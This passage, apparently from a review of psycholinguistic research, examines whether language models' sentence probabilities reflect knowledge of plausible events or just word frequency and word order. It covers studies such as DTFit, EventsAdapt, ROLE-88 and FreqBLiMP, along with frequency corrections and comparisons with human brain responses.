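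A noun's probability in context depends on both its overall frequency and the effect of the context, as with "award" and "battle". Suppose that "book" accounts for one in 1,000 of the words that follow "the" in a model's training text, and "captive" for one in 100,000. If the opening "The terrorist released the" multiplies the probability of "captive" by 100 and that of "book" by 2, the context raises the probability of "captive" 50 times as much. But "book" is 100 times as frequent overall, so it ends up twice as probable. A frequent noun that fits the context poorly is more probable than a rare noun that fits well whenever the difference in frequency is larger than the difference in the context's effect.

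A rare noun may score low because writers seldom use it. It may also score low because it appeared too few times in the training data for the model to learn what it refers to, so the context doesn't raise its probability as much as it should. Only the second cause is a gap in the model's knowledge, but a raw score doesn't separate the two.

### Thirty-nine pairs with a rarer noun

Pedinotti and colleagues built a small test of this kind from the patient pairs in DTFit. They replaced the typical noun in each of 39 pairs with a less frequent word of related meaning. For instance, the botanist examined the flora instead of the plant, and the waiter cleared the tavern instead of the restaurant. The candidates came from WordNet, a large database of word meanings, and from an online dictionary. Each substitute also had to occur fewer than 300,000 times in a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia. This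 limit is loose, because Wikipedia then had roughly three billion words, so it allowed words that occur up to about 100 times per million.

| Model | Accuracy with rarer nouns | Matching count | 95 percent confidence interval | Accuracy on the main patient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.37 | 14 of 38 | 0.23–0.53 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large | 0.53 | 20 of 38 | 0.37–0.68 | 0.89 |
| SDM | 0.51 | 20 of 39 | 0.36–0.66 | 0.91 |

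The accuracies of 0.37 and 0.53 match 14 and 20 correct answers out of 38, but no whole number out of 39, perhaps because one noun was missing from BERT's vocabulary. The Wilson intervals all include 0.5, and a model that guessed would get 14 or fewer right about 7 percent of the time. The test is therefore too small to show that BERT-base is worse than chance or that BERT-large is better than BERT-base. It does show that all three models did much worse than on the main test, although the paper gives no accuracy for the same 39 pairs with their original nouns.

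As in the test of collocations, chance is too high a baseline, because a model that relied entirely on word frequency would score below it. BERT preferred the atypical nouns "book", "gun" and "house". If most of the atypical nouns were as common as these, 14 correct answers would mean that the context often outweighed frequency.

The substitutes are a more serious problem, because many are not true synonyms. A puppy is a young dog, and flora usually means all the plants of a region. Waiters work in restaurants more often than in taverns, so that substitution changes how typical the event is as well as the wording. In another pair, BERT preferred "The carver built the house" to "The carver built the bust". Carvers make busts, but English speakers wouldn't normally say they build them. Pedinotti and colleagues report no new human ratings for the altered sentences, so it is unclear how many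 of the 39 pairs people would get right.

SDM's score is an average of cosines and has no term for how common the candidate noun is, so SDM should have done about as well as before if rarity itself were the whole problem. Pedinotti and colleagues attribute its failure to poor word vectors for infrequent words, meaning that those words were not learned well. Substitutes that fit the sentence badly would also lower SDM's accuracy. Either problem could explain some of BERT's errors too, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of frequency alone.

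### The same event in other words

EventsAdapt provides stronger evidence because it has more items and people rated both wordings. Kauf and colleagues compared scores for sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". They tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, the largest GPT-2, and two newer autoregressive models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and MPT (30 billion parameters).

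People's ratings of the two wordings correlated at 0.90, so the substitutions changed plausibility very little. The models' scores correlated less strongly, from 0.27 for BERT to 0.56 for MPT and RoBERTa. All five models gave more consistent scores to active and passive versions of a sentence, which share their main words.

A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose a sentence's score is the sum of one part that depends on the event and another that depends on the choice of words:

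$$\text{score} = E + W$$

If $W$ is unrelated across the two wordings but varies by the same amount in each, the correlation between their scores equals the share of the variance that comes from $E$:

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(E)}{\text{Var}(E) + \text{Var}(W)}$$

By this estimate, the event accounts for a little over half of the variation in MPT's and RoBERTa's scores and about a quarter of the variation in BERT's. These may be overestimates, since rare words tend to have rare synonyms, which would raise the correlation regardless of the event. $E$ also includes how often people write about teachers buying computers, which is different from how plausible the event is.

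### The same words in another event

Swapping the agent and the patient keeps the words but changes the event. If plausibility determined the scores, the scores of the two versions should not be positively correlated. Human ratings of the two versions had a correlation of −0.29 for items with a person and a thing, and −0.17 (not statistically significant) for items with two living participants. The models' correlations were positive, ranging from 0.57 for RoBERTa on items with a person and a thing to 0.95 for BERT on items with two living participants. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the features of individual words largely drive the models' scores.

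This is true of the scores as a whole, but a model can still distinguish the two versions when their scores are highly correlated. If swapping lowered every sentence's score by exactly 2, the correlation would be 1 and the plausible version would still score higher every time. BERT scored the plausible version higher in 77 percent of the pairs with two living participants, even though the correlation was 0.95. The correlation was high because the swap changed the scores little compared with how much they varied from item to item.

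The contrast with people also depends partly on the choice of items. Kauf and colleagues selected these events because one version was plausible and the other wasn't. When either participant could be the agent, as with the cheerleader and the quarterback, people's ratings of the two versions were also positively correlated.

There is a theoretical reason to expect correlated scores even from a model with the relevant knowledge. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as depending on what the writer wants to express and on whether the writer makes a grammatical error:

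$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here $m$ is the message and $g$ indicates whether the writer expresses it grammatically. A grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart share a message, so if the message is unusual, both get a low probability. Their scores are therefore correlated across pairs, and no single cutoff will separate all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones.

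Hu and colleagues confirmed both predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English sets, the models chose the grammatical sentence in roughly 80 percent of pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences, the best score they tried separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones with a value of at most 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The argument applies only partly to events, because swapping the agent and the patient changes the message. But the two versions still share their words and general topic, which alone can make their scores correlate.

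### What the regression found

To estimate how much plausibility and frequency each contribute, Kauf and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression. A regression predicts each sentence's score from several properties at once, and each coefficient estimates the effect of one property with the others held constant. "Mixed-effects" means that every item also gets its own baseline and its own response to the swap. In simplified form:

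$$\text{score}_{ij} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{implausible}_{ij} + b_2 \log f(\text{agent}_{ij}) + b_3 \log f(\text{patient}_{ij}) + \ldots + u_i + v_i\,\text{implausible}_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ stands for the item and $j$ for one of its versions, $f$ is a word's frequency, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the adjustments for the item, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The full regression also included the verb's frequency, the sentence's average word frequency, its length, the item type, and whether the sentence was active or passive. Frequencies came from Google's counts of words in books.

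The table shows the main coefficients for EventsAdapt. A dash means that the effect was not statistically significant.

| Effect on the score | People | MPT | GPT-J | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible rather than plausible, two living participants | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Further drop for implausible sentences with a person and a thing | −0.37 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
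| Frequency of the agent | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | −0.01 |
| Frequency of the patient | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | −0.01 |
| Average word frequency | – | – | – | – | 0.03 | – |
| Sentence length | – | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Plausibility affected every model's scores, but much less than it affected people's ratings. The frequency coefficients were even smaller, and BERT's were slightly negative, so sentences with more common nouns scored a little lower. Verb frequency had no significant effect in any model. In the same analysis of DTFit, the frequencies of the agent, patient and verb had no significant effect either.

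Frequency has small coefficients even though two sentences with the same words can have a correlation of 0.95. One reason is that words differ in more than frequency. "Laptop" is an uncommon word but may be easy to predict after "bought the", while a more common word may be surprising there. All versions of an item use the same words, so the item's baseline absorbs any such effects that frequency doesn't predict.

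The frequency measures also overlap. The average frequency of the words in "The teacher bought the laptop" depends almost entirely on the frequencies of "teacher", "bought" and "laptop", so it makes little sense to ask about the effect of changing one of these while holding the average constant. The regression divides a shared effect among several predictors. Sentence length, which the researchers measured in tokens for the models, also accounts for part of that effect, because tokenizers split rare words into more pieces.

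The counts are also approximate, because they come from books published up to 2012 rather than from the text these models learned from. Errors in a predictor usually make its coefficient smaller. Kauf and colleagues report that they normalized the continuous variables but not on what scale, so the coefficients of 0.03 for frequency and −0.08 for plausibility are hard to compare directly. The results are good evidence that scores depend heavily on which words a sentence contains, but weaker evidence that overall frequency is the main reason.

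### Matching, adjusting and subtracting

The most direct control is to choose words that are equally common. In a substitution pair, "award" would be replaced with another noun of about the same frequency. In a swapped pair, both sentences contain the same words, so the match is exact, and errors on swapped pairs with rare words are a sign of poor learning. In a list of 19 EventsAdapt pairs that at most two of the five models got right, only one involves a person and a thing: "The milliner adorned the fedora". Getting this pair right requires only the knowledge that a fedora can't adorn anyone. Kauf and colleagues suggest that rare words such as "milliner" may have caused some of the errors in this list, although a single pair is weak evidence.

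Matching limits the choice of test sentences, however. Researchers can instead keep unmatched pairs and adjust for frequency afterwards. For substitution pairs, a simple way is to relate the difference between the two scores to the difference between the two frequencies:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = a + b\,\Delta \log f$$

The intercept $a$ estimates the model's preference for the typical noun when both nouns are equally common. This method avoids the overlapping measures in the larger regression, but it assumes that the effect of frequency is linear and still relies on outside counts.

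A third option is to subtract the model's own estimate of how probable a word is without the context. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, developed a version of this for multiple-choice questions. They observed that different words for the same thing compete for probability. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." The same competition affects the synonym test, because "hostage" and "prisoner" take probability that could have gone to "captive". Their corrected score for a word $w$ in a context $c$ is

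$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid c) - \log P(w \mid \text{neutral context})$$

The neutral context is a short phrase from the task, such as "because". Holtzman and colleagues used one because the models' estimates varied wildly without any context.

In the terrorist example, "the" can serve as the neutral context. The table reuses the earlier invented probabilities and adds "osprey", with invented probabilities of one in 50 million after "the" and four in a million after the full opening. Logarithms are natural.

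| Noun | Log probability in context | Log probability after "the" alone | Full subtraction | Half subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | −6.21 | −6.91 | 0.69 | −2.76 |
| captive | −6.91 | −11.51 | 4.61 | −1.15 |
| osprey | −12.43 | −17.73 | 5.30 | −3.57 |

The raw score ranks "book" above "captive". Full subtraction reverses this but also puts "osprey" first, because people release birds and the context multiplies the probability of this very rare word by 200. The same weakness of pointwise mutual information put "kvass" ahead of "coffee" as an object of "drink". Half subtraction gives a sensible order in this example, with "captive" first and "osprey" last.

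Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, found signs of such overcorrection in real scores. They compared models' probabilities with human judgments of how acceptable 1,450 sentences were, and estimated the best weight $\beta$ for word frequency from the data:

$$\text{acceptability} \propto \frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell}$$

Here $p$ is the sentence's log probability, $u$ is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities without context, $\ell$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a correction for length. A widely used earlier formula sets $\beta$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0. The best $\beta$ was below 1 for every model and tended to be lower for larger models, which are better at predicting rare words from context. But changing $\beta$ alone helped little or not at all, and much of the gain came from $\gamma$. These judgments concern acceptability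 rather than the plausibility of events, so the best $\beta$ for plausibility may be different.

Subtracting word frequency can also remove information about how typical an event is. DTFit's raters judged how common an event was, and some participants are typical partly because they are common in general. People drink water far more often than kvass, but "drink" raises the probability of "kvass" by a larger factor. The corrected score therefore measures how specific a noun is to its context rather than how typical the event is.

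Holtzman and colleagues found a similar problem on some of their tests. With the largest GPT-3 model, subtraction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier ARC Easy. They suggest that the right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, so a high probability without the question helps identify them.

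The choice of neutral context determines what the correction removes. Using "Someone released the" instead of "the" would also subtract the verb's contribution. "Osprey" would lose its advantage if it were as likely after "Someone released the" as it is when terrorists are the subject. The result would be closer to the agent's contribution, which the collocation tests could not isolate.

### Making both sentences equally rare

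*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) varies word frequency without favoring either sentence in a pair, because both sentences draw on the same frequency band. The benchmark tests grammar rather than event knowledge. It contains new sentences for all 67 types of contrast in BLiMP, with 1,000 pairs of each type in each of three bands. Nouns, verbs and adjectives occur between about 3 and 300 times per million words in the highest band and between about 0.02 and 0.16 times per million in the lowest, which is far below the limit in the 39-pair test.

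Rarer words made the sentences much less probable for seven base models with about 4 to 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 77.5 percent in the highest frequency band to 76.0 percent in the lowest, so the change in probability had very little effect on the models' choices. The models also did not need familiar word combinations to do this well. In the lowest band, 86 percent of the word pairs that White and Arase checked, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large corpus of American English.

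Accuracy fell more where a model had to know something about a particular word. In one set of passive sentences, it fell from about 80 to 66 percent. One pair in that set contrasts "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced", so a model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. Pairs that depended on a noun's gender also became harder. One requires knowing that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is a woman.

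People had trouble with some of the same material. Three native speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs, most of them from types where the models' performance had declined. For those types, the speakers couldn't decide on 16 percent of pairs in the highest band and 33 percent in the lowest, and their accuracy on the rest fell from 98 to 88 percent. Restricting the test to pairs that at least two speakers got right reduced the models' decline but did not eliminate it.

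Thematic fit also depends on knowledge of particular words, so the effect of rare nouns on it may be closer to their effect on passives than to their effect on subject-verb agreement. This is a guess, because the grammar results don't test it. A similar test of event knowledge would describe the same events with common, uncommon and very rare nouns, keep both sentences of a pair in the same frequency band, and collect human ratings for every wording. EventsAdapt already allows a smaller test. For each event with two wordings, researchers could check whether a model rates the plausible version higher in both. This would measure consistency better than the correlation between synonymous sentences, because word frequencies would cancel within each swapped pair.

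### What a text predictor should do with a rare word

Language models are trained to predict text, and some words occur in text more often than others. Hu and colleagues point out that "He went to the store" should get a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", since far more sentences begin with "he". The second event is no less plausible, but a model that gave the two sentences equal scores would predict text less accurately without having any more event knowledge. A good model should therefore show an effect of word frequency whether or not it has event knowledge.

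Discussing their own results, Kauf and colleagues likewise regard raw probability as an unreliable indicator of plausibility. They suggest comparing it with reading times instead, because people also read common words more easily. They add that a model confined to plausible events would be a poor model of language, since people also use language to imagine things that don't happen.

The argument doesn't apply to every error on a rare word. Accurate prediction depends on how likely a word is in its context, which may differ greatly from how common it is overall. Writers probably continue "The terrorist released the" with "captive" more often than with "book", although "book" is much more common elsewhere. If so, BERT's preference for "book" is wrong about what people write as well as about what terrorists do. "The carver built the" is different, because writers probably do continue it with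 "house" more often than with "bust". Researchers could check BERT's choices against what people write for openings that are common enough to count in a large corpus.

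## Word order, sentence form and who did what to whom

"The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher" describe the same event. To recognize this, a model has to work out from the grammar that the teacher is the agent in both sentences. But two shortcuts would often give the right answer without this step.

In an English active sentence, the agent comes before the verb and the patient after it, so a model could rely on the usual position of words. It could learn which nouns tend to come before "bought" and which tend to follow it, without representing who is buying. People have a similar habit. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia*, a review of research on language disorders after brain damage, describes a "first noun bias", the tendency to take the first noun in a sentence as the agent.

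The other shortcut is to ignore roles. The words "teacher", "laptop" and "bought" suggest only one sensible event in any order, so a model could score a sentence by how well its words go together.

Swapped pairs can distinguish these strategies. The table shows which version of each pair each strategy would favor. It splits the position shortcut in two because the first noun is not always the one closest to the verb.

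| Plausible and implausible version | First noun taken as agent | Nearest noun before the verb taken as agent | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher bought the laptop" / "The laptop bought the teacher" | plausible | plausible | tie |
| "The laptop was bought by the teacher" / "The teacher was bought by the laptop" | implausible | implausible | tie |
| "which customer the waitress served" / "which waitress the customer served" | implausible | plausible | tie |

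### How often the words are enough

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often people can tell who did what to whom from the words alone. They took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed endings that could reveal the roles, showed participants each verb with its two nouns in random order, and asked which noun did the action. In four versions of the experiment, English speakers were right 88 to 90 percent of the time. Russian speakers were right 87 percent of the time, although Russian marks roles mainly with word endings rather than word order.

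Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10 to 15 percent of such sentences. This may be too low, because people who guess are right half the time. If they know the answer in a share $k$ of the sentences and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 89 percent then gives a $k$ of 78 percent, so the words would leave 22 percent of sentences undecided. The true figure is probably between 11 and 22 percent, because some errors were not guesses. In about 5 percent of the sentences, most people chose the wrong noun, which suggests the words were misleading.

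These figures exclude sentences with pronouns, which made up 85 percent of the original English sample. Many pronouns show their role by their form, as "they" and "them" do. Allowing for this, Mahowald and colleagues estimated that English speakers could tell who did what to whom without word order in about 95 percent of sentences with a subject and an object.

People did best when a living thing acted on an inanimate one, as in "guys cooked food", and worst when the roles were reversed, as in "shops have owners". Sentences with two living participants, which made up only about 8 percent of the English materials, were also difficult, because "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch".

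Small neural networks can use the same information. Mahowald and colleagues trained them to pick out the subject from the vectors of the three words, without their order. Median accuracy across 30 languages was 87 percent, though word endings also helped in some of them. This may explain why language models trained on text with scrambled word order do only a few percentage points worse on many language tasks. Good average performance on ordinary text is therefore little evidence that a model uses grammar to work out who did what to whom.

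### Clefts and questions

Pedinotti and colleagues tested whether models depend on the usual word order by rewriting the DTFit sentences as clefts and questions. For example, "The actor won the award" became "It was the award that the actor won" and "Which award did the actor win?" RoBERTa-large had to fill in the noun that varied. The table shows how well its probabilities correlated with people's ratings of how typical the events were.

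| Role that varies | Plain sentence | Cleft | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.64 | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| Patient | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Instrument | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Time | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Location | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Pedinotti and colleagues attribute the drop in clefts to their rarity and their less usual word order. Word order alone does not explain the results well, and the cleft frame itself seems to lower the correlation more than the order of the participants does. The patient comes before the agent and the verb in both "It was the award that the actor won" and "Which award did the actor win?", yet the correlation fell by 0.38 in clefts and by only 0.13 in questions. Agents had the largest drop of all, even though the usual cleft for an agent, "It was the painter that mixed the paint", keeps the agent, verb and patient in their normal order.

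Locations were hardly affected, probably because a model can reject an off-topic location without working out the grammar.

The paper's main example is an instrument, the key a guard uses to open a door. In the plain sentence, RoBERTa-large gave "key" a probability of 0.22, more than any other word. In "It was with the [blank] that the guard opened the door", its most probable words were "gun" (0.044), "crowd" (0.020) and "sword" (0.016), followed by "key" (also 0.016). The probability of "key" was about a fourteenth of what it was in the plain sentence. Pedinotti and colleagues suggest that the model relied only on the nearby word "guard", which fits "gun" and "sword", since they suit guards better than doors. "Crowd" may have a different explanation, because "with" can also mean "together with", and guards deal with crowds.

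But a cleft might also change what a reader expects. Speakers use clefts to single out one answer when the listener might have another in mind. "It was with the key that the guard opened the door" would be natural if someone had just suggested a crowbar. Without that context, there is little reason to emphasize the key, and a reader might well expect something more surprising. RoBERTa's low probability for "key" could therefore be partly a correct prediction about how people use clefts.

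The human ratings can't settle this, because raters judged how common each event was and never saw the clefts. Asking people to fill in the same blanks would show how much their expectations change. It would also help to know how often RoBERTa still gave the typical noun in each pair a higher probability than the atypical one. In the guard example, all the listed probabilities are below 0.05, so the model made no strong prediction. When probabilities are this low, differences in word frequency could reduce the correlation across unrelated sentences, even if "key" were still more probable than its atypical counterpart.

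The competition for probability between synonyms that Holtzman and colleagues described also affects tests with a single blank. Kauf and colleagues compared scoring methods for masked models and found that whole-sentence scores predicted plausibility more reliably than the probability of the last word or the verb.

### Active and passive sentences

The passive also puts the patient first, but it is much more common than the cleft. Kauf and colleagues compared how people and models scored active and passive versions of the EventsAdapt sentences. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.96. For the models' scores, the correlation ranged from 0.79 for GPT-2 and GPT-J to 0.93 for BERT, and the researchers concluded that the models generalize well from one form to the other.

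The correlations only weakly support this conclusion, because the active and passive versions share their main words. BERT's scores for swapped sentences with two living participants were just as strongly correlated (0.95), although those sentences describe different events.

Pairwise accuracy on passives is better evidence, because neither shortcut favors the plausible version. Kauf and colleagues report that the transformers did about as well on passive pairs as on active ones. On active pairs with a person and a thing, the models chose the plausible version 93 to 98 percent of the time. If they had done so because they preferred "teacher" as the first noun, they would have gotten nearly all the matching passives wrong.

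RoBERTa and BERT still scored active and passive sentences differently overall, while the three autoregressive models showed no significant difference. People's ratings separated plausible from implausible events involving a person and a thing more sharply in active sentences, whereas BERT penalized the implausible events more heavily in passive ones.

A model that is accurate on passives can't be relying on a simple rule that the first noun is the one acting, but it could have learned separate statistics for active and passive sentences. Its training text contains many passives, so it may have learned both that people often come before "bought" and that they often come after "bought by the". It would then do well on both forms without connecting them. To test this, researchers need a verb that the model has seen in only one form.

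*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a test in which people and models learned a made-up verb, "blork", from active sentences only. Its subjects were nouns for white things and its objects were nouns for red things. No known English verb has this restriction, so neither people nor models could work out the pattern from a similar verb. The researchers then tested the verb in active and passive sentences.

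The models were consistently less accurate on passives, while people's accuracy dropped the least. For BERT, the 95 percent interval for the effect of sentence form ran from 4.13 to 6.80. For people it ran from −2.18 to 0.46, which includes zero, and the data favored a statistical model with no effect of form by a factor of about 16. People treated "blork" as a verb that can be passive, although they had never seen it used that way.

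This result shows that what a model learns from active sentences need not carry over to passives. Some of the models' success on EventsAdapt may therefore depend on passives of the same verbs in their training data. The classifiers that Kauf and colleagues trained on the models' internal states also lost accuracy when they were trained on one form and tested on the other. But the result doesn't show that the models' knowledge of ordinary verbs is tied to sentence form. A few rounds of extra training on one artificial verb are very different from training on many thousands of uses of "buy", and a restriction based on color gives a model nothing familiar to build on.

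### Predicting the verb from its participants

Words such as "was" and "by" mark the roles in passives, but English can also reverse the usual order without them. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT with sentence openings such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and its swapped version, "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had". The missing word is a verb, and "served" suits only the first opening. The test set, ROLE-88, has 88 openings, which Ettinger selected from the materials of a brain-response study by Chow and colleagues.

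This design removes several problems. Both openings contain the same words, and the test compares two probabilities of the same verb, so the verb's frequency cancels out. Both participants are usually people or animals, so animacy is a less useful cue. The patient comes first, so taking the first noun as the agent gives the wrong answer.

BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability after the right opening in 75.0 percent of cases, and BERT-large did so in 86.4 percent. These results rule out a strategy based on words alone. When Ettinger required the probability to be higher by more than 0.01, the figures fell to 31.8 and 43.2 percent. She considered this threshold lenient, because the share of people who completed the sentence with the verb differed by 0.233 on average between the two openings.

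However, a fixed difference in probability is a questionable standard because it tests both whether the model distinguishes the roles and whether it gives the verb a high enough probability to begin with. If BERT gave a verb a probability of 0.009 after one opening and 0.0001 after the other, it would fail, even though the verb was 90 times as likely after the first.

BERT often failed to predict people's most common choice of verb, which was among BERT-base's five most probable words in 27.3 percent of cases and among BERT-large's in 37.5 percent. Even for the sentence openings where people agreed most, BERT-large reached 52.9 percent. Ettinger concluded that BERT can tell the two word orders apart, and that its poor predictions come from weak event knowledge or a poor grasp of what the roles imply.

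Her examples illustrate both abilities. For what a bear had done to a girl, BERT-large predicted "attacked", "killed" and "eaten". For what a girl had done to a bear, it predicted "taken", "left" and "entered" instead. BERT-base predicted "killed" and "bitten" in both cases. In the restaurant example, both models ranked "served" first in either order, but BERT-large gave it a probability 0.6 higher when the waitress was the agent.

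The nearest-noun shortcut remains a possible explanation, since "the waitress had served" is a familiar sequence whatever comes before it. To see which nouns mattered, Ettinger replaced them with generic words, as in "which one the waitress had" or "which customer the other had". BERT-base still had the expected verb among its top five in 26.1 percent of cases without the patient and 22.7 percent without the agent, so it didn't depend much on either noun. BERT-large fell from 37.5 percent to 18.2 percent without the patient and to 21.6 percent without the agent. It was apparently using both nouns, while the shortcut requires only the nearest one. It could still have been adding up each noun's association with the verb, as in the additive account of the collocation results.

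ROLE-88 is small, and Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, calculated that it had only a 26 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two best models. They used GPT-3 to write a larger set, ROLE-1500, removed about two-thirds of what it produced, and tested 22 models. Most did worse than on ROLE-88. RoBERTa-large had the expected verb among its top five predictions in 26.1 percent of cases, down from 55.7 percent. The best model, a version of ALBERT, reached 29.0 percent, and GPT-3, which had written the sentences, reached 24.6 percent.

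This doesn't show that the models fail to understand roles. When two people completed a sample of the new sentences, their first choice matched the expected verb only 10 percent of the time, and they hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Many of the openings evidently allow a wide range of verbs. Shivagunde and colleagues also couldn't measure how the models responded to the swap, because the expected verb was the same for both versions in some pairs.

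### Swapping nouns, changing the verb or replacing a noun

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) compares three ways of making a verb implausible, using materials from the original experiments on people. The materials for changing the verb form come from Kim and Osterhout, and those for the other two come from Chow and colleagues.

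| Condition | Pairs | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-arguments | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
| Change-verb | 96 | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |
| Replace-argument | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |

In the swap-arguments and change-verb conditions, the same participants end up in the wrong roles. In the replace-argument condition, the roles stay the same but a new noun fits the verb less well. A model that used only associations between words could succeed in that condition, because "illustrator" and "hired" go together better than "readers" and "hired", but it could not tell a sentence from its swapped version.

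Lee and colleagues measured the surprisal of the verb $w$ in its context $c$:

$$S(w, c) = -\log_2 P(w \mid c)$$

The effect for each pair is the surprisal of the verb in the implausible version minus its surprisal in the plausible one. When the verb is the same, this equals

$$\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid \text{plausible context})}{P(w \mid \text{implausible context})}$$

For example, if a model gives "served" a probability of 0.08 with the waitress as agent and 0.02 with the customer as agent, the surprisals are 3.64 and 5.64, and the effect is 2. Each additional point doubles the ratio between the two probabilities. Unlike a whole-sentence score, this measure does not include the probability of the words before the verb, such as "which waitress the customer".

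The researchers tested seven models: three sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. In every model, swapping two nouns had a smaller effect than replacing one. GPT-2 small responded clearly to the replacement but showed no sensitivity to the swap, as one would expect of a model that ignores roles. The other models did better, and RoBERTa-large did best. Changing the verb form had by far the largest effect in every model.

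Lee and colleagues then trained classifiers to judge a verb's plausibility from the model's internal state at that verb. When nouns were swapped or replaced, accuracy stayed close to chance for GPT-2 small, reached about 70 percent for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and reached 80 to 90 percent for RoBERTa-large. For swapped nouns, accuracy fell from about 90 to 70 percent in RoBERTa's final layers, so the model may lose some of the information before it makes its prediction. The classifiers were almost perfect when the verb form changed, but this means little, because they only needed to tell "-ed" from "-ing".

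### Do the models confuse the agent with the patient?

A model might fail on swapped nouns because it wrongly treats the customer as the agent. Lee and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' attention. A transformer divides its attention among many heads, each with its own weights for the words in the sentence. In GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-large, the researchers found the head that gave the most weight to the subject when the model processed the verb. They then checked how much weight that head gave to the object.

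In the swap-arguments condition, the GPT-2 head gave 0.53 of its attention to the subject in both plausible and implausible sentences, and 0.18 to 0.19 to the object. The RoBERTa head gave 0.68 to 0.70 to the subject and 0.05 to 0.06 to the object. Since the swap barely changed these values, Lee and colleagues argue that the models probably identify the roles correctly but have trouble using them to judge the verb.

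These numbers are weaker evidence for correct roles than they appear. The researchers chose each head because it attended most to the subject, from 144 heads in GPT-2 small and 384 in RoBERTa-large. In "which customer the waitress served", the subject is also the noun closest to the verb, both before and after the swap, so a head that attended to the nearest noun would produce the same pattern. Comparing these sentences with passives, where the agent follows the verb, would separate the two possibilities. However, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) reports that some attention heads do capture roles, even though the similarity between whole sentences depends more on syntax.

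### Readers also miss role swaps at first

People don't immediately notice every role swap either. Chow and colleagues found that the N400, an early brain response, was about the same size whether the waitress had served the customer or the customer had served the waitress, but it changed when they replaced a noun. Kim and Osterhout likewise found no larger N400 for sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring". GPT-2 small matches this early human response to swapped and replaced nouns more closely than the larger models do.

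*Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* sets out two main explanations for the missing effect. Readers may not use roles to predict the verb, or may not do so quickly enough. Alternatively, the N400 may reflect how closely the verb is associated with the other words rather than a prediction about the whole sentence. However, *The Relation between Thematic Role Computing and Semantic Relatedness Processing* describes an experiment in which the noun's role did affect the N400 at the verb, but only by about 0.6 microvolts.

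Readers do register the problem slightly later. *Category Mistakes Electrified* reviews several studies in which sentences such as "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam" produced a P600, a positive swing in electrical potential about 600 milliseconds after the word, instead of a larger N400. When people have time to complete a sentence themselves, they take the roles into account, as the difference of 0.233 in ROLE-88 shows. These completions are the fairer standard for event knowledge, because people's first response can miss a swap even when they know who serves whom in a restaurant. A weak early effect is therefore not evidence that the knowledge is missing. A language model has no later stage at which to correct its probability for the verb.

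Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the change-verb condition that the models and human readers use different mechanisms. Swapping the nouns and changing the verb form both put a participant in the wrong role, and people's N400 is insensitive to both. The models respond weakly to the swap but very strongly to the changed verb. If the models used a single process to assess the fit between roles and verbs, the two conditions should have similar effects. The researchers suggest that the models use cues from particular words, perhaps because "devoured" and "devouring" are separate items in their vocabulary.

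The difference between the conditions is real but may have other causes. The changed verb is a different word, so the conditions no longer match in word frequency. "The hearty meal was devouring" also has an inanimate subject, which is a strong clue that something is wrong, while the swapped sentences have two people. The N400 and surprisal may not be comparable either. Surprisal reflects everything that makes a word unexpected, whereas people's brains seem to respond to "devouring" mainly with a P600. A model's surprisal could therefore differ from the N400 pattern even if the model assigned roles much as people do. A fairer comparison would change the verb form in sentences with two living participants, such as "The customer was served" and "The customer was serving", after a context that makes only one of them plausible.

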